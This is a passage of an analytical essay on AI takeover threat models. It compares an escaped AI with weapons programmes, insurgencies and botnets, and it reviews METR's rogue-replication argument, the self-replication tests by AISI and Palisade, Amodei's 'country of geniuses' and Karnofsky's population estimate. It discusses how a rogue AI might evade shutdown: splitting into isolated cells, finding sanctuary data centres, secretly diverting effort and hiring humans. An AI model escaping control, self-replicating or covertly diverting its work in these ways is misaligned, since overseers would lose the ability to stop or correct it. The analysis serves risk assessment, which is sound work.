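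The largest trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core set of laboratory tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish,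 so they overestimated both the novices' ability and the AI's usefulness.

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices answered biology questions or did programming and other computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The obvious explanation for the difference between the two results is that novices lack practical skill, which an AI can't give them through a screen.

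Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the laboratory participants' conversations with the AI. In many cases the AI had given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues can't say how many of the misled participants would have failed later anyway. But the 2025 trial doesn't show that a lack of practical skill will keep holding novices back as the advice improves.

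A larger benefit in such a trial wouldn't show that a novice with AI could replace a weapons programme. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and tested separate tasks. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, combine the steps into a complete project or avoid detection.

### Automated laboratories and simulation

An AI wouldn't need to teach anyone if machines could do the laboratory work. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that some automated laboratories already run around the clock. As the title suggests, people still have to step in when something goes wrong. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, as George Mason University (2024) summarises it, that new tools create problems that require new expertise.

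General-purpose laboratory robots are less advanced. *LabVLA* (2026) presents an AI system for controlling them, which its developers tested mostly in simulation. They also tested it on four benchtop tasks with one real robot, and they call the gap between their results and a system reliable enough for a working laboratory "substantial". *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary science. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily, but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

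A fully automated laboratory would also need something to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. Those criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally good plan.

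The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed for the next one but failed to apply it. Jia and colleagues say this kind of judgement takes humans years to acquire, but it might be quicker to train into an AI than manual skill because it requires no physical work.

Simulation could reduce the number of experiments an AI needs. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without test explosions since 1992, partly through computer simulation. But those simulations depend on data from more than a thousand earlier tests, and a programme developing something new would have no such data. Living organisms are also much harder to predict than nuclear materials. When a drug company's AI generated tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that nobody had shown that any of them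 could be made. She added that promising drugs can fail after years of development.

### Too high or too low?

In some ways, the historical programmes are too demanding a measure of what an AI would need. The Manhattan Project had to discover whether a bomb was possible at all, and it paid for several routes at once. Brookings puts its average cost at $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars, but that average covers only the first four bombs and includes the cost of factories that went on to produce more. South Africa later built six nuclear weapons with a small fraction of the Manhattan Project's workforce. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, but it was preparing for war with another superpower and wasted much of its effort. A less ambitious or better-run programme would need fewer people.

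In another respect, the programmes make the task look too easy, because the governments behind them supplied land, electricity, a budget and legal protection, most of which doesn't appear in a count of scientists. South Africa's programme needed far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, but it still needed a government to build and protect its plant. An AI working alone would have to hide from every government, as Aum did, and might not have the hundreds of willing followers that Aum had.

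For nuclear weapons, leaving out the state is clearly the larger error, since an AI could match every scientist at Los Alamos and still have no way to produce the fissile material. For biological weapons, it is less clear which error is larger. They require less industrial plant, so more depends on practical skill and organisation, and the trials so far are too small and too old to show how much of either an AI can supply.

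Both errors are smaller if a government that already has a weapons programme uses an AI in it. The government would already have the factories, technicians and legal protection, so the AI would only have to do the part of the work that accounted for about 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

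## Criminal networks and insurgencies that survive pursuit

After Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground, Japanese police arrested the sect's leaders. Its weapons programme soon ended, and it never carried out another attack on that scale. An AI running outside anyone's control would probably face a similar response once people noticed it, and would have to survive while governments tried to destroy it. Many human groups have faced that problem, and researchers have tallied the outcomes.

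### How often hunted groups survive

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a RAND study, traced 648 terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, with their members carrying on in other groups. The other 268 had ended, and most of their members had given up terrorism.

| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 |
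|---|---|
| Members turned to politics or peaceful protest | 43% |
| Police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| The group achieved its goals | 10% |
| Armed forces defeated it | 7% |

Police and armies ended about 126 of the 648 groups (19%), while about 27 (4%) won. These figures make survival look easier than it was, because the database excludes groups that police broke up before their first attack, and some of the groups still active in 2006 were only a few years old. Many groups also stopped because they reached a settlement or accepted an amnesty. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI, so its pursuers might have to destroy it where a human group would have made peace.

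Outcomes varied greatly with group size. According to RAND, nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members. Policing worked well against groups with fewer than 1,000 members and almost never against larger ones. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that size protects a group, since groups that last longer have more time to recruit.

An AI with enough chips could reach 10,000 copies in an afternoon, but this would not give it the protection that a human network gets from having 10,000 members. The members live in many different places, among relatives and neighbours who may refuse to talk to the police, whereas copies in one data centre can all be switched off together.

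Insurgents, who fight to overthrow a government or secede from it, did much better than terrorist groups in general. In *How Insurgencies End*, Connable and Libicki (2010) studied 89 insurgencies, using data from 2006. The government had won 28, the insurgents had won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were still going on. Insurgents thus won 36% of the conflicts that had ended. But the sample came mostly from an existing list of civil wars, so these groups had already grown strong enough to fight one. Using 36% as the odds for an AI that had just escaped would ignore the groups that failed before reaching that point, which account for most failures.

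### What the survivors had

The tables in *How Insurgencies End* make it possible to compare insurgents who had certain advantages with those who did not:

| Insurgents' situation | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed or ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary from a willing host | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Sanctuary from an unwilling host | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Support from a state that continued | 19 | 3 | 10 |
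| Support from a state that stopped | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Support from non-state groups only | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Hierarchical organisation | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Networked organisation | 3 | 7 | 14 |

A sanctuary is a place where insurgents can rest, train and store supplies out of their pursuers' reach. An outside sponsor may provide one, along with money and weapons. Of the insurgencies whose state support lasted, 19 won and 3 lost, while of those whose support stopped, 2 won and 8 lost. Some of this difference probably arises because sponsors abandon insurgents who are already losing.

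The Greek civil war is better evidence that sanctuary itself matters, because the sponsor withdrew for its own reasons. Greek communists fought from bases in Yugoslavia until July 1949, when Marshal Tito closed the border because they had sided with Moscow in his quarrel with the Soviet Union. The war was over by the end of the year. The cause of the defeat is still uncertain, because the Greek army had improved and the insurgents had begun to hold ground against an army about ten times their size.

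An AI's equivalent of a sanctuary would be a data centre that its owner or host government refused to switch off. A government might refuse if the AI was useful to it, for example by hacking its rivals. But Yugoslavia sheltered the Greek communists partly because it had nothing to fear from them. An AI that seemed to threaten every state would have more trouble finding a host.

Most groups also need help from the people around them, including money, places to hide and silence when the police ask questions. RAND attributes the success of policing largely to local knowledge, which allows police to find and infiltrate a group. Informers inside the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, helped bring about the stalemate that led to peace talks. Police would find it harder to recruit an AI's copies as informers, but they could recruit any people who rented buildings or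 received hardware for it.

An AI looks strongest in redundancy, the ability to replace lost parts with spares. The Tupamaros, urban guerrillas in Uruguay, organised themselves into columns of 30 to 50 people so that, in theory, a single surviving column could rebuild the movement. The security forces still crushed them in a fairly short campaign and imprisoned most of their leaders. A surviving copy of an AI would be better able to rebuild than a surviving column, because it would have all the skills of the lost copies. It would still need computers, money and a way to avoid whatever caught the others.

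Governments had beaten 7 of the 24 networked insurgencies (29%) and 18 of the 57 hierarchical ones (32%), which offers little support for the idea that loose networks are especially hard to destroy. Only 3 of the networks had won (13%), compared with 20 of the hierarchies (35%). Connable and Libicki point out that weak insurgents may organise as networks because they have no alternative. Still, if an AI split its copies into isolated cells, limiting communication between them would reduce what a captured cell could reveal about the others, but also what the cells could achieve together.

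Groups face a similar trade-off between how much they do and how hard they are to find. The Tamil Tigers fought the Sri Lankan government from about 1983 and won limited self-rule in 2002. But they had an army and land to defend, which gave government forces something to attack, and those forces had destroyed them by 2009.

### Emotet, Conficker and LockBit

Criminal software is a closer comparison for an AI than guerrillas are, because its operators can replace lost equipment quickly and work from another country.

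Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took control of several hundred of the servers that ran it, and Ukrainian police arrested two suspects. That April, the police used their control to remove the program from infected machines around the world. It was one of the most thorough botnet takedowns, yet Emotet returned in November, when another criminal network, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot had already infected. The police had seized the servers, but most of the people behind Emotet were still free and kept their knowledge and business partners.

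The Conficker worm, by contrast, survived because its remaining copies were too scattered and too harmless to be worth removing. It appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of computers. In 2009 an alliance of companies and researchers largely blocked its makers from controlling it, but nobody could clean every machine. Hundreds of thousands were still infected years later, though by then the worm was doing almost nothing.

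LockBit was once the most active ransomware group in the world. It supplied its software to other criminals in return for a share of the ransoms. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and their partners seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and took over the group's website. LockBit had a new site running within a week.

Its reputation took much longer to recover. The police had used the seized site to show affiliates that many of them had been identified, and in May they named the alleged leader, a Russian beyond the reach of Western courts. The agency reported that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. An intruder leaked more of the group's internal data in May 2025, but the group released a new version of its software that September.

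In both the Emotet and LockBit cases, people who were still free rebuilt what the police had taken. Deleting every copy of Emotet did not end it, but deleting every copy of a rogue AI would, because the AI would be both the software and the operator. Missing one copy of the AI would be a more serious mistake, though, because that copy could do the rebuilding itself.

A large AI also can't hide on just any computer. Emotet was a small program that ran on ordinary office machines. Suppose an advanced model takes up ten terabytes. A common type of server with eight AI chips has about 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 16 of these servers to run, and probably about 20. Twenty servers contain 160 expensive chips, which would have to be in one place or in several places with fast connections between them. Smaller models need far less hardware, but they are also less capable.

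### METR's case that shutdown would be impractical

METR's 2024 estimate of fraud income was part of its argument about rogue replication. In this scenario, capable models leak or their developers release them, and some end up running with nobody able to stop them. METR found no decisive barrier to these agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

A rough calculation gives a number in that range. At $2 per chip per hour, $300 million a year rents about 17,000 chips, or 107 groups of 160. If each group produced 15,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second and each copy used 50, the chips could run about 32,000 copies. Running day and night, the copies would work as many hours as 135,000 full-time employees. Any of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten.

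METR also concluded that it would be impractical for authorities to shut down a large share of the agents if they spread over many small, hidden groups of chips and used known methods of staying anonymous. The Emotet botnet gives this some support, since it returned within a year of being taken down by police from eight countries.

METR nevertheless decided not to make tests for this threat a priority. The scenario depends on several conjectures, including that capable models get out, that the agents obtain large amounts of computing power and that the authorities can't stop them. If four such conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time. METR also thought it unclear whether such agents would become an important threat even if they spread. Human criminals would still be using the same models, and AI companies would be running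 far more powerful ones.

### Could the world cut off the chips?

Safety researchers disagree about whether governments could stop a rogue AI of roughly human ability by denying it chips. Those who think this would fail point out that a great many chips are already scattered around the world, that nobody tracks most of them, and that some sellers and cloud companies ask customers few questions. Even if most countries imposed strict controls, a few might not. It seems that an AI without superhuman ability could exploit these gaps and divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells with different security arrangements, so that finding one would not expose the rest.

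Their opponents accept that it would be hard to stop an AI from committing crimes for money, but think it would be much easier to stop it from spending the money on chips. They add that a larger population of rogue AIs would be easier to detect. It would also have far less computing power than the leading companies, so it would fall further behind as they improved their models.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The researchers who doubt that a shutdown would work claim only that the world might fail to get rid of a rogue AI completely. They don't claim that it could get even 5% of the world's chips or that the ability to survive would be enough for takeover, and they expect its position to worsen as governments control newer chips more carefully.

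### What tests have measured

In 2025 AISI tested seven leading models on the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep running. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only nine when the tasks were at their hardest. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency but failed the identity check completely.

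These results predate a test that Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported in May 2026. In the test, an agent broke into another computer, copied its weights there and started a working replica, which then attacked further machines. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes the experiment as the first known demonstration of its kind.

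The rise matters because a population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. Each attempt could raise an alarm, and a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself at a 6% success rate but only between one and two at 81%.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasts his warning with the view of critics who thought the test computers were far too easy to break into. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting alone. The critics have a good point, since the 81% figure applies only to the machines in the test. The experiment also measured how well an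 AI spreads but not how long it lasts once people are hunting for it, and Emotet's operators needed both abilities.

Defenders have done less testing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that advanced AI runs across many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop it. Companies are experimenting with systems that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. Researchers don't yet know whether these systems would stop an AI built to evade them.

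### Surviving is not winning

Twelve of the insurgencies in Connable and Libicki's sample lasted at least 20 years before they ended. Governments won seven of them and insurgents won three. This suggests that guerrilla leaders from Mao Zedong onwards have been wrong to teach that insurgents win by outlasting the government.

UNITA, an Angolan movement founded in 1966, shows how long a group can last without coming close to national power. At least a dozen governments helped it over the years, including China, Egypt, South Africa and the United States, but none committed fully. UNITA held considerable territory but never took the capital. It was still fighting when its leader, Jonas Savimbi, died in an ambush in 2002.

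Ambitious aims made victory less likely. RAND found that since 1968, no terrorist group that wanted to rule several countries or remake society had succeeded. An AI attempting to take over the world would have a similarly broad aim. Most of the groups that won wanted something narrower, such as a change of policy or control of a territory, and their terrorism usually had little to do with getting it. Several Armenian groups, for example, disbanded when the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent.

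The insurgents who did take power often had an opponent that collapsed. The United States withdrew its support from the Cuban government in March 1958. That summer, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against an army of 30,000 to 40,000. After some well-publicised defeats, the demoralised soldiers began to desert or change sides, and the government had fallen by the end of the year.

The Taliban had more advantages than most. American and allied Afghan forces shattered them in 2001, and the survivors retreated to Pakistan. Using data collected in 2006, Connable and Libicki rated them only "marginally competent", a judgement they soon considered out of date. By 2009, by their account, the Taliban had a safe refuge, outside money, strong support among rural Pashtuns, and an opponent that governed a poor country and was democratic in name only. Of the eight insurgencies against governments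 of that type that ended in a clear victory for either side, the government had won just one. The Taliban had also ruled most of Afghanistan before 2001. In August 2021, as American troops left, the Afghan army collapsed and the Taliban took Kabul.

An AI might gain a refuge and a sponsor by making itself useful to a state. It would struggle much more to find a population that saw it as one of their own, and it could not count on its opponents collapsing. An AI could therefore become able to survive well before it could take over. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares several fictional scenarios of escaped AIs, follows this order in its own timeline. AIs begin to replicate out of control in mid-2026, when they are still too weak to be a major threat, and a far more capable one escapes in October 2027.

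An AI that merely survived could still make other dangers worse. If governments agreed to slow AI development, companies would have to comply, but a rogue AI could keep trying to improve itself. Some researchers think this would make a slowdown noticeably less likely to work. Others reply that governments able to enforce a slowdown on every company could also keep most chips away from a rogue AI. That seems right while the slowdown lasts, but governments would have to keep up enforcement for years, and the AI might need only one surviving copy to start again.

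## The "country of geniuses" and other whole-population comparisons

A rogue AI that merely survives is still weaker than the governments hunting it. Some writers compare an AI that could overpower governments to a whole population of very able people. The best-known comparison comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do, he summed up the AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

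In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei turned the phrase "country of geniuses" into a warning. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He then asks readers to assess the situation as the national security adviser of a major state. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would probably call it the most serious national security threat in a century. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), who covered the essay for *Fortune*, noted that Amodei didn't say which earlier threat he had in mind.

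The adviser has five worries, only the first of which is about AIs taking power for themselves. The country might be hostile. Terrorists might use its people as mercenaries. A dictator or a company might already control it and use it to dominate everyone else. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment, and the changes it brought might destabilise the world.

Amodei makes a sufficiency claim about that worry, which is that the country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. No such country has existed, so we can't reason from something it has done, as we can with Cortés or a ransomware gang. Amodei points out that people once feared the same of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Neither took over the world, though both had huge armies and industries, so his claim depends on how much more the geniuses' intelligence and speed would achieve.

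### What the definition bundles together

Amodei's definition gives the AI all of these properties at once:

- It is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet.
- It can work on a task by itself for hours, days or weeks.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
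- It runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

An AI could have almost any of these properties without the rest. The Conficker worm ran on millions of computers but had no intelligence. The AI that broke HAWK produced a frontier research result, but a researcher guided it. OpenAI's agents worked together for days on the Hugging Face attack, which shows persistence and cooperation but not genius in most fields.

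Some of the properties also trade off against each other because they depend on the same chips. Suppose a model reaches the level of a Nobel laureate only when it does a thousand times as much computing on each problem. Chips that could run 50 million ordinary copies could then run 50,000 copies at that level, or 50 million at a thousandth of the speed.

Intelligence is made up of different abilities. In the LabBench test, the best agents interpreted past experiments well but were poor at choosing the next one. Amodei accepts that AIs have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but thinks this may not matter in the end because they are improving fairly evenly at everything. He may be right in the long run, but an AI could be dangerous in one field long before it was a genius in most of them, so an adviser who waited for the whole "country of geniuses" to appear would be too late.

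### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could overthrow humanity without being geniuses, because there would be so many of them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, assumes that each AI is only about as capable as a skilled person working from a computer, and that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it.

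The number is large because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever has the hardware to train the first human-level AI can also run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his inputs from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive in about 2036.

1. Training the AI takes 10^30 calculations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second.
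3. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 300 million years of running time, or 300 million copies for a year each.

Karnofsky compares these roughly 300 million AI copies with a world working-age population of about 5 billion. They would equal 6% of that population, but this understates how much they could work, since copies running day and night would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

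The AIs could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly increase their number to billions. He asks readers to imagine a population of skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours and growing, who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argues that anyone who would fear those humans should also fear the AIs.

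In this estimate, the number of copies rises with the amount of computation needed for training. If training a human-level AI took only 10^28 calculations, the same amount of computation would run 3 million copies for a year instead of 300 million. If human-level AI were easier to train, its population would therefore be smaller at first, though it would probably arrive sooner.

### How the inputs look now

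Karnofsky's estimate that a human-level AI would need 10^14 calculations a second has held up fairly well. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion calculations per token. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Matching that person's speed would take between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 calculations a second, and Karnofsky's figure is near the top of this range. The comparison covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and a true human-level AI might need more computation.

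His training figure is still far out of reach. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, from 2026, estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The 2025 analysis estimated that the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, which OpenAI used to run its models, could do about 10^25 calculations a day. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world would take more than six years to do 10^30. Training uses chips more efficiently than answering users' questions, but a training run of that size would still take years.

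So the first human-level AI will need either much more hardware than exists or much less training than Karnofsky assumed. In the second case, the number of copies today's chips could run is the more useful figure. Epoch AI estimated it for OpenAI in two ways. The first divides GPT-5's output of about 19 trillion tokens a day by the roughly 240,000 tokens' worth of thinking a person does in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks and gives 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two, Epoch estimated 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

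Epoch also mentions an older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain and gives about 100,000 workers instead of 7 million. Epoch stresses that the 7 million are workers only on tasks the AI can already do, and could not take over 7 million people's jobs, so none of these numbers should be read as a headcount.

With that warning, the central estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 chips implies that the world's 20 million AI chips could support about 290 million. That is close to the population Karnofsky gave to a single developer, but it would take every AI chip in the world. Amodei's 50 million would need about 3.4 million chips at human speed, a sixth of the world's supply, and about 34 million at ten times human speed, more than exist. The number of chips is growing and models are coming to need less computing power, so this limit may not last long.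 AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

### Putting 300 million workers to use

Whoever has the copies must still be able to use them. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have to decide what they should do, in what order, and who would check their work. A million researchers would need a lot of organisation, though drones watching a city might need little. Most inventions are also worth nothing until somebody has built and tested prototypes, obtained approval and found a factory, so hundreds of millions of extra minds in a single year might mostly produce untested designs.

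This weakens Karnofsky's account of explosive growth more than his conclusion, because far fewer than 300 million useful AI workers could still be dangerous and do much of what he describes.

Karnofsky also says little about rival governments. At 2021 prices, 10^30 calculations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so a government would probably be paying. If the United States and China each feared that the other would build such AIs first, each might put its project in a fortified site with its own power supply and train the AIs for military work. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters" where humans couldn't switch them off, and suggests they might get one by recruiting human allies to rent property or by faking their activity on a company's servers. In an arms race, a government trying to keep out foreign spies might build the headquarters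 for them.

Cold Takes considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no one AI could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not protect humans if the AIs sided with one another against them. The reply is valid, but it depends on his initial assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Copies of a single model may well have similar aims, but it is much less clear that American and Chinese models, whose developers trained them to defeat each other, would cooperate.

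### Companies and states

Large organisations already combine the work of many minds, so they are a natural test of whether a large number of minds working together leads to takeover. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace took the usual argument that advanced AI threatens humanity and replaced "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and they can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, they should end up controlling the future. Corporations cause problems, but few people think they will destroy humanity.

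Others accept the comparison and draw the opposite lesson. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes people who conclude that corporations are themselves a misaligned superintelligence and that governments should control them much more tightly or even abolish them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that a company cannot think a thought that none of its members can think. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes a hypothetical company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. The company could hire a strong player, but thousands of colleagues would hardly improve that player's moves. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a crowd of people from around the world who voted on their moves. Companies do far better on work that can be divided into pieces, such as designing an airliner, which no single engineer could do as well as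 Boeing.

*Are corporations superintelligent* adds that companies don't gain speed either, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. It also argues that ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have made Einstein's discovery of general relativity.

This is a good answer for Amodei's geniuses, each of whom is supposed to think better than any human. It applies much less well to Karnofsky's AIs, which are no more intelligent than people. A population of them would therefore have much the same limits as a very large company, apart from speed and ease of copying.

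Karnofsky's AIs are united in a way that a company's employees are not. Employees have families, consciences and a fear of prison, and most would refuse to help their company kill everyone. The company also operates among other companies and governments that are at least as strong. Grace anticipates replies of this kind and says that they change the argument. If human staff keep corporations safe, the case for AI risk has to show that AIs would lack a similar restraint, which Karnofsky only assumes.

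The premise that companies have never taken over also has an exception. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the East India Company as a firm that took on some of the powers of a state. It ruled much of India for about a century, with its own army and tax collectors, until the British government took over its territories in 1858. A company can therefore conquer a large population when local rulers are divided and its home government allows it.

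*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace picked the wrong organisations, because the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. States also have a much worse record. They have conquered their neighbours many times, and some have killed millions of their own citizens. No state has conquered the world, but that offers little reassurance about AI, because every state that tried had to fight people as intelligent as its own.

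### A country without a country's assets

Unlike a real country of 50 million people, a data centre has no territory, economy or army, which is the obvious objection to Amodei's comparison. Amodei calls the AIs' lack of bodies the best counterargument to his claim. He answers that they could take over existing robots, design new ones, or pay and manipulate people to act for them, and that people already do much of their work for others they have never met.

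Grace goes further, arguing that people owe most of their power to the knowledge, tools and markets of the society they live in, and only a little to their own intelligence. The Manhattan Project still took years with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists alive at the time, working on it. An AI somewhat more intelligent than a person should therefore not be expected to outdo a whole society. If its wages go to its owner and it has no legal rights, it also can't build up wealth as a person could.

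The country of geniuses partly answers this, since 50 million geniuses are a society. Grace allows that many AIs together might achieve what one could not, and says that the outcome depends on how much AI labour there is and how much of it goes into seizing power. But her point about ownership still stands, because the geniuses would start out as a company's property, in a building that belongs to somebody else.

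Bottlenecks are a separate problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that new abilities change the world only as fast as people and institutions adopt them, which usually takes decades. Amodei accepts part of this. He says in his definition that the physical world may limit the AIs' speed, and in June 2026 he pointed out that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulators. He expects AI to overload that system unless it is reformed.

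An attacker wouldn't wait for a regulator, though, so slow adoption is better evidence about AI's effect on the economy than about its danger. But physical bottlenecks delay attackers too. If a takeover requires factories, the geniuses must either build them or win over the people who own them.

Adoption also matters because it determines what AI tools the geniuses' opponents have. Grace argues that the right comparison is with people who use the best AI tools available, and those people keep improving. Amodei's adviser has only human staff to help against a single country of geniuses, but a real adviser would also have AIs, perhaps slightly worse ones.

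The value of a slight lead is therefore crucial. In June 2026 Amodei suggested that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but he gave no calculation to support this. Three years might matter that much if AI is improving AI very quickly, but a lead of a few months could well be too small to defeat everyone else.

### Intent, and the choice of 50 million

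South Korea has about 50 million people, a modern army and many engineers, but most governments don't worry much about it. They know roughly what its government wants. The adviser's alarm at the country of geniuses comes partly from its ability and partly from having no idea what its people will do.

Amodei agrees that "if it chose to" is the key question. He rejects both the view that training will inevitably make AIs seek power and the view that they will simply do as they are told. Karnofsky deliberately sets intent aside. He argues that very few things could end civilisation if they tried, so anyone about to create another should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but ability alone doesn't determine how dangerous something is. Two governments with enough nuclear weapons to wreck the world, for example, have coexisted for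 decades.

The size of the country is hard to defend as a threshold. The 2024 definition has "millions" of copies, and the January 2026 essay has 50 million people. By June the figure was 100 million, with 10 million each for military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and science. Some readers asked why anyone should plan for 50 million rather than for a much smaller number, which would not yet threaten civilisation, or for trillions, by which point it would be far too late.

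One answer is that the number roughly matches what could run on the hardware that companies are building. AI 2027 describes a million copies running at 50 times human speed, which would do as much thinking as 50 million people, and any AI population that grows to trillions must first number in the millions. This makes 50 million a plausible size for a future AI workforce, but it doesn't show that a takeover needs that many. RAND puts the staff of a top state's most important hacking operations at 1,000 people, and successful coups have begun with far fewer.

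### What the image takes for granted

The image is most useful for getting officials to ask better questions about a very capable AI. Someone who hears that a model has a high benchmark score may ask what products it will improve, but someone who hears about 50 million foreign geniuses will ask who commands them, what they own, whom they trade with and whether anyone could stop them. These questions apply whether the danger comes from the AI itself or from its owner.

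But the word "country" suggests answers to some of these questions. A country has a government that can direct its people toward a common goal, whereas copies of an AI mostly do what their users and developers ask. If 50 million copies could secretly divert only 1% of their effort, the diverted effort would be equivalent to the work of 500,000 geniuses.

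## Bodies, legal identity and social standing

AI systems equivalent to half a million geniuses in a data centre still could not collect a parcel, sign a lease or stand for election. The hackers, conquerors and plotters in the earlier comparisons had bodies and legal identities without having to acquire them, and many also had rank or a good reputation. Accounts of their achievements rarely mention these advantages because their human rivals had most of them too. An AI has to find a substitute for each one, and some substitutes work much better than others.

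### Hired hands

A body lets a human attacker travel, guard a building, threaten somebody face to face and handle materials. It also lets him see where he is and what is in front of him.

An AI can pay people to do some of this. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, and its suggested errands include inspecting a shopfront and collecting a package. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, so workers don't have to rely on an unknown AI to pay them.

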